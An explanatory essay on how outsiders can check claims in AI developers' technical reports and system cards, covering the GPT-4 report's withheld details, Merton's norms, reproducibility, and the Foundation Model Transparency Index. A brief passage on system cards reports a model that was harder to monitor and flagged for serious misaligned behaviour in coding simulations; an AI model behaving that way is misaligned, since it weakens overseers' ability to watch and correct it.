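# Outside scrutiny of AI technical reports that withhold architecture, data and methods

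## The GPT-4 report and the idea of judging claims by impersonal standards

A technical report presents an AI developer's new model, its test results and some account of how the developer made it. Technical reports look like scientific papers, and for years they served much the same purpose. Other researchers learned a method from them, tried it and found out whether the results held up. Many reports on the most capable models now give the results but omit most of the method, so people outside the company need other ways to check the claims.

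The best-known early case is the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, a 98-page document that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published on 14 March 2023. GPT-4 was a large language model, a program that takes in text (and, in this case, images) and produces text in reply. The report gave GPT-4's scores on professional and academic exams, including the bar exam, and on benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that researchers use to compare models. It also included a system card, OpenAI's account of the model's risks and what the company had done about them. The programmer Simon Willison (2023), in a launch-day note titled *Tuesday, 14th March 2023*, recommended the appendices, which had examples of elaborate prompts and of harmful answers before and after OpenAI's attempts to suppress them.

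OpenAI wrote very little about how it had built GPT-4. It said that the model was a transformer, the usual design, that the training text came from public and licensed sources, and that people's ratings of the model's answers had guided a later stage of training. In the sentence that made the report notorious, OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications" of large models and declined to give further details of the architecture, the model's size, the hardware, the computing used in training, the construction of the dataset or the training method. It also said that it was committed to independent auditing and planned to share more technical details with additional, unnamed third parties, who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against scientific value.

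The next day James Vincent of The Verge published *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, an interview with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Vincent asked why a company that had promised in 2015 to "freely collaborate" with others had changed its approach. "Flat out, we were wrong," Sutskever said of the earlier openness. Of the two official reasons for the change, he said competition mattered more for the moment, but safety would become as important as models grew more capable. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the company was "on the wrong side of history" on openness and favoured publishing more of its research, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025).

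### How a language model is made

OpenAI's list covers what goes into a language model and how it is made. The papers on GPT-4's predecessors, GPT-2 and GPT-3, describe these things more fully.

A developer starts by gathering a large amount of text, mostly from the web, filtering it and cutting it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI collected the text for GPT-2. It took the pages behind every outbound link on the forum Reddit that had earned at least three "karma", a score that users give each other. It left out links made after December 2017 and removed duplicates and all Wikipedia pages, which left slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), lists five sources and the weight of each in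 a table. Filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, supplied 60% of the training examples, and Wikipedia supplied 3%. OpenAI favoured the sources it thought better, so training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the Common Crawl text.

Readers can use details like these to work out what a model has had the chance to learn, and from whom, and which scores to distrust. The GPT-3 team had tried to remove benchmark questions from the training text, and reported that a bug had left some of them in. Retraining the model would have cost too much, so the team measured the effect on its results and either dropped the affected scores or marked them with an asterisk.

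The architecture is the layout of the calculations that turn a run of tokens into a prediction of the next one. The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside that layout. A model assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each one given those before it:

p(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × … × p(token n | tokens 1 to n−1)

During training, a computer compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable, and repeats this billions of times. GPT-2 had 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 96 layers and 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions to see how performance changed with size. A reader who doesn't know a model's size can't tell whether a better score came from a better method or just a bigger model.

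Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used in training. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens imply about 3 × 10²³ operations. Readers can also check such figures against one another. For a GPT-3 version with 2.7 billion parameters, the paper puts the compute at roughly 50 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations a second. The rule of thumb gives 56, which is close enough to suggest that the published size, data and compute are consistent. The paper also identifies the hardware as V100 chips in a cluster that Microsoft provided. OpenAI withheld every number that a reader would need to make the same calculations for GPT-4.

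After this process, a model can continue any text it is given, but it is not yet a useful assistant, so developers train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people rate or compare the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the preferred kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI announced at the launch that it had spent six months "iteratively aligning" GPT-4, using lessons from ChatGPT and from a programme in which testers attacked the model. The report withholds the training method, including how OpenAI did this. That omission matters more to readers now than it did in 2023, because improvements in capability increasingly come from such later training, as heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* reports, citing an international group of scientists.

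OpenAI had withheld parts of its work before GPT-4. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it announced GPT-2 but declined to release the full model, the dataset or the training code, for fear that people would use them to produce deceptive or abusive text. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, called the decision unusual for a field that normally shared its models freely. But the description of GPT-2 was public, and OpenAI admitted that some researchers could rebuild the model from it. OpenAI's follow-up on the release reported that a group from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built GROVER, a model in the style of GPT-2. With GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI sold access to the model but no longer published a description of how to build it.

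### The first objections

Ben Schmidt, a vice-president at Nomic AI, which maps large collections of text, was among the first to post the sentence in the GPT-4 report that withheld these details. In *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, Schmidt (2023) argued that training data shapes what a model produces, including its biases, and that people need to know those biases to decide where not to use the model. Because the recipe for GPT-2's dataset was public, others had recreated it, and Nomic had just mapped the copy and found it "crazy easy" to turn up awful material. Nomic had also mapped a reproduction of the web text behind GPT-3, but Schmidt could not tell which of the bad pages OpenAI had filtered out, and for GPT-4 there was no public recipe to copy.

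Schmidt overstated the problem in writing that OpenAI's choices made informed decisions "impossible", since anyone with access to GPT-4 could question it and look for bias in the answers. Schmidt made a better case to Vincent with the comparison of a self-driving car, which Schmidt would not trust if its training had included no snow. A description of the training data can alert testers to conditions they had not thought to try.

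William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI and creator of a widely used programming library, objected to the report's academic form. He told VentureBeat that an academic paper gives others a way to validate its benchmark results, usually the data and some code to run. A company may announce that its product is ten times faster than a rival's, and readers will be skeptical. But OpenAI, he said, had written 90-odd pages that felt academic and were "masquerading as research". Falcon compared GPT-4 to fried chicken with a secret ingredient, which other cooks can tell is different without being able to find out why. Other researchers therefore cannot build on the model, and would struggle to suggest a fix if it went wrong. Falcon granted that OpenAI had every right to stop others from copying its models, and remarked that many of the people complaining were its competitors.

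Other researchers made similar complaints to Vice, in *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy*. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, found it hard as a scientist to rely on results she could not verify or replicate. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thought the name "technical report" was misleading. *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* (Mollman, 2023) collected mockery of the company, much of it about the word "open" in its name. Schmidt suspected that the secrecy had a third motive, avoiding lawsuits, because artists and writers can hardly sue over the use of their work if they cannot find out whether a developer used it.

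### Technical reports, model cards and system cards

Kambhampati's complaint about the name raises the question of what such a document should contain. Developers publish three kinds of document, and readers expect different things from each.

The technical report developed from the research paper. It describes a model as a technical achievement, and readers expect it to include results and enough of the method to make sense of them.

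The model card has a narrower purpose. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a one- or two-page record to accompany any released model, written for users, policymakers and affected people as much as for engineers. It covers the model's version and type, intended uses, uses to avoid, test data, performance measures and ethical concerns. Most importantly, it breaks results down by group, so that a good average doesn't conceal a face-analysis system's poor record on darker-skinned women. Mitchell and colleagues did not ask companies to reveal proprietary training techniques. They accepted that a developer might be unable to describe its training data in full, and in that case asked for a minimum, such as how the data is distributed across the relevant groups. A model card for GPT-4 could therefore omit much of what OpenAI withheld, but it would have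 to include more about the data than OpenAI disclosed.

A system card is a safety document, published with a model or after it, in which the developer describes the tests it ran for dangerous or unwanted behaviour, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. OpenAI pointed to the GPT-4 system card for first steps towards independent auditing. Because system cards are about safety, even a long one can contain almost nothing about how the developer made the model.

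Falcon's charge still stands because the GPT-4 report presented exam and benchmark scores as findings, even if a generous reader could say that much of what OpenAI published as a technical report was in the spirit of a system card. An older account of what makes findings scientific helps explain what is wrong with findings that others cannot test.

### Merton's norm of universalism

The American sociologist Robert Merton gave that account during the Second World War, when German officials were dismissing some physics as un-Aryan. *The Normative Structure of Science* (Merton, 1942) sets out four norms that scientists hold each other to, though they may not always follow them. The first, universalism, requires scientists to judge a claim by "preestablished impersonal criteria", meaning whether it fits observation and what they have already confirmed. The race, nationality, religion, class and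 personal qualities of the person making it are irrelevant. Merton's example was that a Nuremberg decree cannot invalidate the Haber process, the industrial method of making ammonia.

As part of universalism, Merton also held that scientific careers should be open to anyone competent. He told how Charles II rebuked the Royal Society for wanting to keep out John Graunt, a tradesman who had founded the study of population statistics.

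When only the developer can test a reported result, readers have to judge the claim by its source. They can believe it because the company has a good record and employs able people, or doubt it because the company has a product to sell. This problem arises even if the developer is honest and the report is accurate. Letting a few chosen outsiders look also strains the second half of the norm, because outsiders then need an invitation, however competent they are.

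Two more of Merton's norms apply to the GPT-4 report. Under one, scientists owe their findings to the community, so Merton called secrecy "the antithesis of this norm". Under the other, organised scepticism, they suspend judgment on a claim until they have examined it by empirical and logical standards. They cannot examine it if the material they need is missing.

Merton also thought science saw so little fraud because rivals can check each other's work. Merton found no satisfactory evidence that scientists' virtue was the reason. Merton expected trouble where experts address laypeople more than each other, since laypeople often cannot tell a sound claim from a spurious one. A technical report that also launches a commercial product comes close to that situation, because its readers include customers and investors, and its expert readers cannot check much of it.

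The norm of universalism applies to claims "whatever their source", including a company's claims about how well its model performs. Scientists cite these claims and customers rely on them. The AI researcher Prithviraj Ammanabrolu wrote of GPT-4, "It's a product. Not science." He meant this as a criticism, but it could also be used to argue that scientific norms don't apply to companies. Companies do have a legal right to keep their methods secret. Merton himself quoted an American court ruling of 1897 that an inventor may keep a discovery from the public, and he recognised that private property in technology conflicts with the sharing of knowledge. But a developer that withholds its methods cannot expect others to treat its results as established on its word.

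Working scientists often betray the ideal Merton described, and sociologists have drawn up a matching list of counternorms, in which "particularism", judging work by who did it, is the opposite of universalism. Even so, most scientists still value Merton's norms as the ideal, according to *A Critical Examination of the Ethics of AI-Mediated Peer Review* (2023). *Position* (2024), a paper on inflated claims about AI, points out that double-blind review, in which neither authors nor reviewers know each other's names, puts universalism into practice. Researchers in industry appeal to the same standard. In a Twitter quarrel that appears in *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Elon Musk that research must be "correct and reproducible" to qualify as science.

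### Reproducing and replicating a result

LeCun's word "reproducible" is easy to confuse with "replicable." The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes the two. Reproducing a result means obtaining it again from the original data, with the same code, methods and conditions of analysis, which catches errors and fabrication in the original work. Replicating a result means reaching a consistent one in a new study of the same question with newly collected data, which shows whether the finding holds beyond the original data. Two studies can count as agreeing without matching exactly, provided the difference is no larger than the uncertainty in what they measure.

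To reproduce a language model's test score, an outsider needs the same model, questions and test setup, meaning the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget. To reproduce the model itself, the outsider needs the training data, the code and a very large number of chips. Replication could mean testing the same model on new questions, or training a new model by the published method to see whether it performs similarly. GROVER was a rough example of the second approach. Falcon recalled that Anthropic and other companies had replicated many of OpenAI's earlier results because they knew how OpenAI had achieved them, and saw the GPT-4 report as OpenAI's way of preventing that from happening again.

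In April 2023 Anna Rogers, a language-processing researcher, drew a practical rule from this, proposing that what is "not open and reasonably reproducible" cannot be a required baseline (Willison 2023, *3rd April 2023*). A baseline is the existing model that a new method has to beat, and reviewers had begun to expect comparisons with OpenAI's models. Under Rogers's rule they could no longer reject a paper for omitting such a comparison. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) is more permissive, arguing that closed models suit some scientific purposes but not others, depending on what a researcher wants to infer. It faults researchers who choose a closed model without considering or recording the reasons.

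Not everyone can reproduce a published result. The GPT-3 team could not afford to retrain its own model, even to fix a known bug. Falcon said of Google's papers that perhaps four people in the world could follow the recipe, "but it's there if you want to try". Publishing the recipe still makes a large difference for universalism, because four laboratories with no stake in the answer can settle whether a result holds. Everyone else can then believe it without trusting the company that announced it.

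## What developers disclose and what they leave out

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton started in October 2023, is the fullest count of what AI companies publish. A foundation model is a general-purpose model, such as GPT-4. The researchers wrote 100 questions, which they call indicators, and give a company one point for each one it has answered publicly in enough detail.

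*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing; 30 cover the model itself, including its architecture, test results and risks; and 36 cover what happens after release. The team asked 23 companies to write a report covering every indicator, and seven agreed. For six more companies that it considered too important to leave out, the team searched websites, model cards and papers itself, with help from an AI agent. For each of the six, the agent found published material on 8 to 17 indicators that the team's specialists had missed.

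Two team members then scored each company on each indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Every company received its draft scores and could reply, and these replies raised the final scores by almost 10 points on average. A company that puts effort into replying will therefore score higher than an equally open company that doesn't.

The index counts all points equally, so a company earns as much for publishing its terms of use as for publishing its training compute. A company earns a point by publishing an answer, and the scoring does not include checking whether the answer is true.

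### How GPT-4 scored on data size

The GPT-4 entry in *OpenAI* (2024), from CRFM, the Stanford research centre that publishes the index, shows how the team arrives at a score. One indicator is whether the developer discloses the size of the training data. To earn the point, the developer must give the size of each type of data to one significant figure, in a suitable unit such as words or tokens (for example, "4 trillion tokens").

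OpenAI scored zero on data size. The scorers justified this only by quoting the GPT-4 report's sentence about the competitive landscape and safety, and they used the same sentence to explain zeros for data sources, training compute, hardware, training time, energy use and several other indicators. The standard was not demanding, since a company may round its answer heavily and OpenAI's GPT-3 paper had given the number of tokens.

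OpenAI earned some points on the index for GPT-4 by describing how it used classifiers and a word list to filter erotic text out of the training data, and by naming Microsoft as the owner of the hardware. It earned another point for disclosing the stages of development, because the system card mentions pretraining, RLHF and some further steering of the model, even though nobody could repeat those stages from what OpenAI wrote.

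### Why the average fell in 2025

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score | Who gathered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The index team |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies; the index team for six |

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose in 2024, in large part because companies had to write their own reports for the first time, in which they disclosed new information on about 17 indicators each. In the 2025 edition, the latest, the average fell by 17 points. IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

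Most of that drop comes from a change in which companies the team scored. The scores that Wan and colleagues give imply that the average for the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell by only five or six points, to 49. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5 and pulled the overall figure down by more than eight points. The departure of companies with above-average scores in 2024 accounts for the other three or so points. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also finds that the share of companies that submitted reports when the team approached them fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

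Although the nine returning companies' scores changed little overall, IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16. The other seven all lost points, with Mistral down 37, Meta down 29 and OpenAI down 14.

Changes to the indicators make even this comparison uncertain. The team replaced 55 of the 100, altered 36 and kept nine. Some changes made points harder to earn. A company used to get a point for saying that its model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Other changes made points easier to earn, since a company need only name its five largest data sources of each kind, and can sometimes get credit for explaining that a supplier holds the information. The scores alone can't show which effect was larger. Mistral and Anthropic also stopped writing their own reports, and companies that don't write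 their own tend to score lower.

But some companies did withdraw information they used to publish. AI21 Labs said in 2024 that it had trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming its compute provider. Meta had disclosed that it used 16,000 chips for an earlier model, but for its newer one it gave the type of chip and the total hours, not the number of chips. Several leading companies therefore became more secretive, although the 17-point drop exaggerates the change across the industry.

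### The best-kept secrets

Companies say far more about rules and safeguards for using their models than about how they build them. On average they earned 75% of the points for safeguards that apply once a model is in use and 69% for their acceptable-use policies, but 26% for compute and 15% for the properties of their training data, such as its size and mix of languages. Eight of the 13 companies earned no points for data properties. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute they used in the final training run.

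No company adequately disclosed how many of the test questions its model might have seen in training. OpenAI had tried to do this for GPT-3 in 2020. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on capability tests, and two of those, AI21 Labs and IBM, also published the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat them.

Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that companies treat their computing resources as a competitive advantage. Anthropic's own explanation for 27 indicators is the same sentence, which says that the information is proprietary. Google gave more specific reasons. It argued, for example, that a figure for training compute, combined with the number of parameters and other details, could help competitors or bad actors work out its approach.

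Anyone who knows a model's training compute and number of parameters can calculate the amount of training data using the usual rule of thumb for training compute, so Google has a good reason not to publish two or more of these numbers. It is a weaker reason to withhold all three, as Google did for Gemini 2.5.

IBM, by contrast, answered all 34 questions about what went into its model, Granite 3 8B, and put its cost at about $10 million. This shows that a company can sell AI models and still say how it makes them. It is less clear that a company could do so at the frontier, because a developer that spends far more on a model has more to lose by explaining it. Developers say the least about compute for the models that, by the research group Epoch AI's estimates, probably took the most compute to train.

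### Open weights with undocumented methods

Five of the 13 companies let anyone download the parameters, or weights, of their main models, and these five disclosed more on average than the others. But three of the best known, Alibaba, Meta and DeepSeek, scored only 26, 31 and 32. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared 16 notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI and found that none included the data recipe the definition requires.

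In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026), a researcher at Ankara University, examined 40 language-model technical reports spread across the years 2020 to 2026. Türkoğlu drew them at random from the 64 suitable reports linked in the documentation of a widely used library of model code maintained by Hugging Face. The library contained 171 language-model architectures on 13 November 2026, but 80 of them had no linked paper, so the study leaves out the models with the worst documentation.

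Türkoğlu wanted to know what developers claimed as new and whether they had tested it. If a developer says that a redesigned component made its model better, the direct test is to train the model with and without that component, keeping the size, data and number of tokens the same. If the developer changes several things at once and beats a rival's model, nobody can tell which change helped.

Twelve of the 40 reports claimed no novelty in architecture or training. The other 28 made 73 claims of novelty. Developers supported 19 of these with a controlled comparison, 20 with a comparison in which other things had also changed, and 34 with no comparison. Türkoğlu points out that an untested claim may still be true, but earlier researchers who tried many proposed changes to the transformer in one shared codebase found that most did not help.

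Only four of the 40 reports gave results from more than one training run or the amount of variation between runs, and all four predate 2024. Most reports (29) gave the number of training tokens, but only 12 gave the compute, and only two described the data mixture well enough for someone else to rebuild it. One report, on the model OLMoE, gave all three.

These numbers come from AI coders, and no human has checked the coding. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each read all 40 reports and had to support every judgment with a quotation, which a script then searched for in the report. Grok 4.7 settled their disagreements. On whether a developer had tested a claim properly, the first two models had a respectable Cohen's kappa of 0.67, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That score covers only the 51 claims that both models picked out. Another 53 appeared on only one model's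 list, and Grok alone decided how to handle them. Agreement about data mixtures was poor, at 0.30, which weakens both the count of two reports and the count of one that depends on it.

The study also excludes anything developers published outside their reports. OLMo was released with its training data, which makes it one of the few fully open models, yet the coders recorded that its report did not describe the data mixture. Türkoğlu's figures are best read as a measure of how much the reports alone disclose.

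Türkoğlu proposes seven rules for developers who write these reports. The first five match things the study counted, and the last two rest only on argument.

1. Compare the model with and without each new part, or say that you ran no such comparison.
2. Report more than one training run, or say that there was only one.
3. Test rival models again under the same setup, and say which scores you copied from elsewhere.
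4. Let outsiders test the model, and report any third-party evaluation.
5. Give the data mixture, the number of tokens and the compute.
6. Separate new parts from borrowed ones, say where the borrowed ones came from, and put the established name beside any new name.
7. Describe how the code differs from that of the most similar public model.

Twenty-four of the 40 reports met none of the first five rules, and no report met more than three. Several of the rules would take almost no effort to follow, because a developer can meet them by admitting that it didn't do something. Türkoğlu also asks developers who cannot disclose a fact to name the omission, as OpenAI did in its notorious sentence about GPT-4, so that readers know what they cannot check.

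Open weights may reveal little about a developer's methods, as with Mistral 7B, which anyone can download. Its developers retested the rival models themselves and mentioned an independent human evaluation, so they followed rules 3 and 4. But they did not disclose the training data, the number of tokens or the compute. An open model's design is hard to hide because people need the code to run it. Türkoğlu compared the library's code for Qwen3, an Alibaba model, with its code for Meta's Llama, and found that the main change in one component came down to two new lines and two altered ones. The data and training can't be compared this way because the downloaded files contain no readable record of them.

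### Long system cards, short accounts of training

Developers of closed models now put much of what they disclose into system cards, which have grown very long. In *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) counted about 476,000 words across 22 model and system cards and the pages published with them. The system cards averaged around 30,700 words, and Anthropic's were the longest. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has about 28,000 words, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index by the same group.

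In 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Very little of the card is about how Anthropic made the model. The contents list allots about a page to training data and process, and the rest covers subjects such as dangerous capabilities, alignment, the model's possible welfare and users' experiences.

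For its next models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic described the training data as "a proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. This is too vague to earn a point for data sources by the standard the index team applied to GPT-4. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, the architecture, and the training data and methods as undisclosed, much the same as OpenAI's list in 2023.

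The cards are more useful on safety, and developers include results that reflect badly on their products. Anthropic reported that the new model had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, and said that changes to its standing instructions had largely fixed the problem. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reported favourable results, such as Astra receiving about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks. But OpenAI took those tasks from its own internal work, so an ordinary reader cannot rerun them.

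A card can also show outsiders which product a score belongs to. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5, the public version, has extra safeguards. Where these take effect, it scores about as well as an older model, Opus 4.8. A customer who tried to reproduce a Mythos 5 cybersecurity result with Fable 5 could therefore get a much lower score, even if Anthropic had reported its result accurately.

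The 2025 index allows a rough comparison of what five large developers disclose. It covers everything they had then made public about their main models, including Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3. Each figure is the share of available points that a company earned.

| Topic | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it acquired the data | 25% | 8% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Data properties | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
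| Compute | 0% | 0% | 11% | 22% | 11% |
| Basic facts about the model | 25% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Risks | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Safeguards in the model | 80% | 80% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic and OpenAI published much about risks and safeguards but almost nothing about what went into their models. Meta, which had released its model's weights, disclosed more about its model and less about safety. Google and xAI disclosed little about either, though xAI has since improved. Campsie and colleagues describe xAI's model card for Grok 4.6, which came out in August 2026, as the first extensive documentation for any Grok model.

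Readers may be unable to compare two cards even when both cover the same topics. Campsie and colleagues found that some developers fill their cards with benchmark scores while others concentrate on safety tests or the decision to release. Developers may also report scores on the same benchmark using different tools, subsets of the questions or amounts of reasoning.

Developers sometimes publish the document late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card some weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, although it had written one for Llama 2. Of the 13 companies in the 2025 index, only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested their main models for risks before release and published the results when the models came out.

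## Which claims can be checked without the missing details

The gaps in the GPT-4 report make some of its claims much harder to check than others. A customer could ask GPT-4 a thousand exam questions and count the right answers without knowing how many parameters it had, but could not find out which part of the training had produced those answers. Technical reports make five main kinds of claim, and outsiders need different things to check each one.

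| Claim | Example | Is the finished model enough? | What else a check needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | "The model gets 86%" | Nearly | The exact version, questions and test setup |
| Absence | "The model cannot do X" | Enough to refute it, not to confirm it | The weights, or a version without filters |
| Generalisation | "It passed the bar exam, so it can help lawyers" | For one user's own tasks, often | The training data, and results from real use |
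| Cause | "This training reduced harmful answers" | No | The same model without that training |
| Prediction | "We can forecast how a larger model will perform" | No | The smaller models' results, size, data and compute |

### Scores, absences and everyday use

A score is the easiest claim to check. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and anyone who runs the same version on the same questions in the same way should get close to that. Small differences in setup can change the result. A commenter on *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored 79% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 when the US government's testing centre ran it and 85% when the ARC-AGI team did. A matching score doesn't prove that the model can answer new questions, because its training text may have included the test.

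A single success refutes a claim that a model lacks an ability, but a failure may only mean that the tester used the wrong prompt. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave GPT-4 a thousand whole numbers, half of them prime, and asked whether each was prime. The March 2023 version was right 59.6% of the time when asked for only a yes or no, not much better than guessing, and 84% of the time when told to think step by step. A tester who had tried only the short prompt could have reported in good faith that GPT-4 could barely recognise primes.

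Filters also make it hard to check what a model can do, because a customer may see the same refusal whether the model lacks an ability or the product blocks it. An outsider who has the weights can run the model without the product's filters and train it further to see whether the ability appears. If it doesn't, that is evidence that the model lacks the ability, but not proof.

Anna Rogers and Sasha Luccioni, in *Position*, distinguish users whose work resembles a model's training data in every way that matters from users whose work doesn't. A law firm that knows nothing about GPT-4's training data cannot tell which group it is in, even though the model's bar exam score suggests that it can do legal work. The firm can try the model on its own documents, which is probably more useful to it than any disclosure, but other firms won't learn much from the trial.

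*Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* (Rogers, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with an anecdote. ChatGPT had become famous for explaining, in the style of the King James Bible, how to remove a peanut butter sandwich from a VCR. Rogers tried to get the same answer but accidentally typed "CVR". The response kept the biblical style but gave only generic instructions for wiping something sticky off something electrical. Whether the original answer showed any understanding of sandwiches and video recorders depends on what similar text was in the model's training data, which only OpenAI knew.

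When a developer claims "human-level" performance, readers also need to know which people it tested and how. *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* finds that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to reliably measure the difference between human and model performance.

### The 82% reduction in harmful answers

OpenAI announced that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5, the earlier model behind ChatGPT, to respond to requests for disallowed content. Outsiders with access to both models could measure a difference of this kind, but they could not find out what caused it.

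Outsiders could not repeat OpenAI's measurement exactly, because OpenAI published only examples of the requests and they had to use their own. Chen and colleagues found that in March 2023 GPT-4 directly answered 21% of their sensitive questions and GPT-3.5 only 2%, whereas OpenAI had found that GPT-4 answered fewer than GPT-3.5. By June GPT-4 had fallen to 5% and GPT-3.5 had risen to 8%, so GPT-4 answered about 38% fewer than GPT-3.5.

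These numbers suggest that the size of the reduction, and even its direction, depends heavily on which requests and versions the tester picks. They don't refute OpenAI's numbers, because the questions were different and the versions may have been too. Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat the comparison, because both versions of GPT-3.5 that Chen and colleagues tested are no longer available.

The report attributes the reduction to OpenAI's safety work. It says OpenAI added two things to RLHF: a set of safety-related prompts, and automatic classifiers that rewarded the model for refusing when it should. But GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways. OpenAI had filtered erotic text out of GPT-4's training data, and a more capable model may be better at recognising a harmful request. The 82% reduction could come from any mixture of these.

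To separate them, someone would have to compare GPT-4 with and without the safety methods, as Türkoğlu recommends for any new part. Only OpenAI had the model from before that training. It ran a similar comparison on exams, which outsiders also couldn't repeat, and found that GPT-4's average score hardly changed after RLHF.

Developers can be wrong about why their model performs well, even when they hide nothing. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, beat its predecessors ELMo and GPT-1 so clearly that many researchers credited its new training method. *On “Scientific Debt” in NLP* (2023) compared the three under similar conditions and found that the older models, or simple variants of them, could match or beat BERT. Researchers could discover this because they knew how to build all three models.

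### Predicting GPT-4's loss

OpenAI also claimed that it had predicted how well GPT-4 would do at its basic task of predicting text, using only models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. It fitted this formula to the small models' results:

L(C) = aC^b + c

- **C** is the training compute.
- **L(C)** is the final loss, a measure of how badly the trained model predicts a test text. OpenAI gave it in bits per word. A loss of one bit means that the model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one half.
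- **c** is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because no model can fully predict what someone will write next.
- **b** is a negative number that sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks. If b were −0.1, ten thousand times as much compute would divide that part by about 2.5.
- **a** sets the size of the shrinking part.

OpenAI then put GPT-4's compute into the formula, and on the report's chart GPT-4's actual loss lies almost exactly on the curve. The result is impressive if OpenAI described it accurately. OpenAI said it made the prediction shortly after training began, without using partial results, but it published the prediction only after it knew GPT-4's final loss.

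Outsiders have caught mistakes in published curves of this type. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used more than 400 training runs to work out how to divide compute between a larger model and more data, and used the result to train a model called Chinchilla. One of their charts showed each run as a dot, positioned by model size and compute and coloured by loss. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, extracted the dots from the PDF and refitted DeepMind's formula to 240 of them.

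DeepMind's fit implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens of data per parameter, but the new fit gave about 20, the ratio DeepMind had used to train Chinchilla. DeepMind had also reported that one value lay between 0.454 and 0.455, a precision that Besiroglu and colleagues calculated would take some 600,000 training runs. DeepMind's researchers then confirmed that the discrepancy arose because the program searching for the best fit had stopped too early. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) has since checked the correction again, using 115 points from a published chart and no new training runs.

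A reader can measure the points on OpenAI's chart and refit the curve, which might reveal a fitting error. But this would only check OpenAI's curve against OpenAI's own points. To test the law itself, an outsider would need to add other models to the chart, which OpenAI made impossible.

It scaled the compute axis so that GPT-4 equals 1. If G is GPT-4's true compute and x is a model's share of it, then C = xG, and the formula becomes:

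L = (aG^b)x^b + c

Readers can estimate b, c and the combined quantity aG^b from the chart, but not a or G separately, because any value of G fits the dots equally well with a suitable value of a. Someone who trains a small model with 10²⁰ operations therefore can't tell where on the axis it belongs. The axis also combines model size and data into one number, so nobody can refit the curve as Besiroglu and colleagues did.

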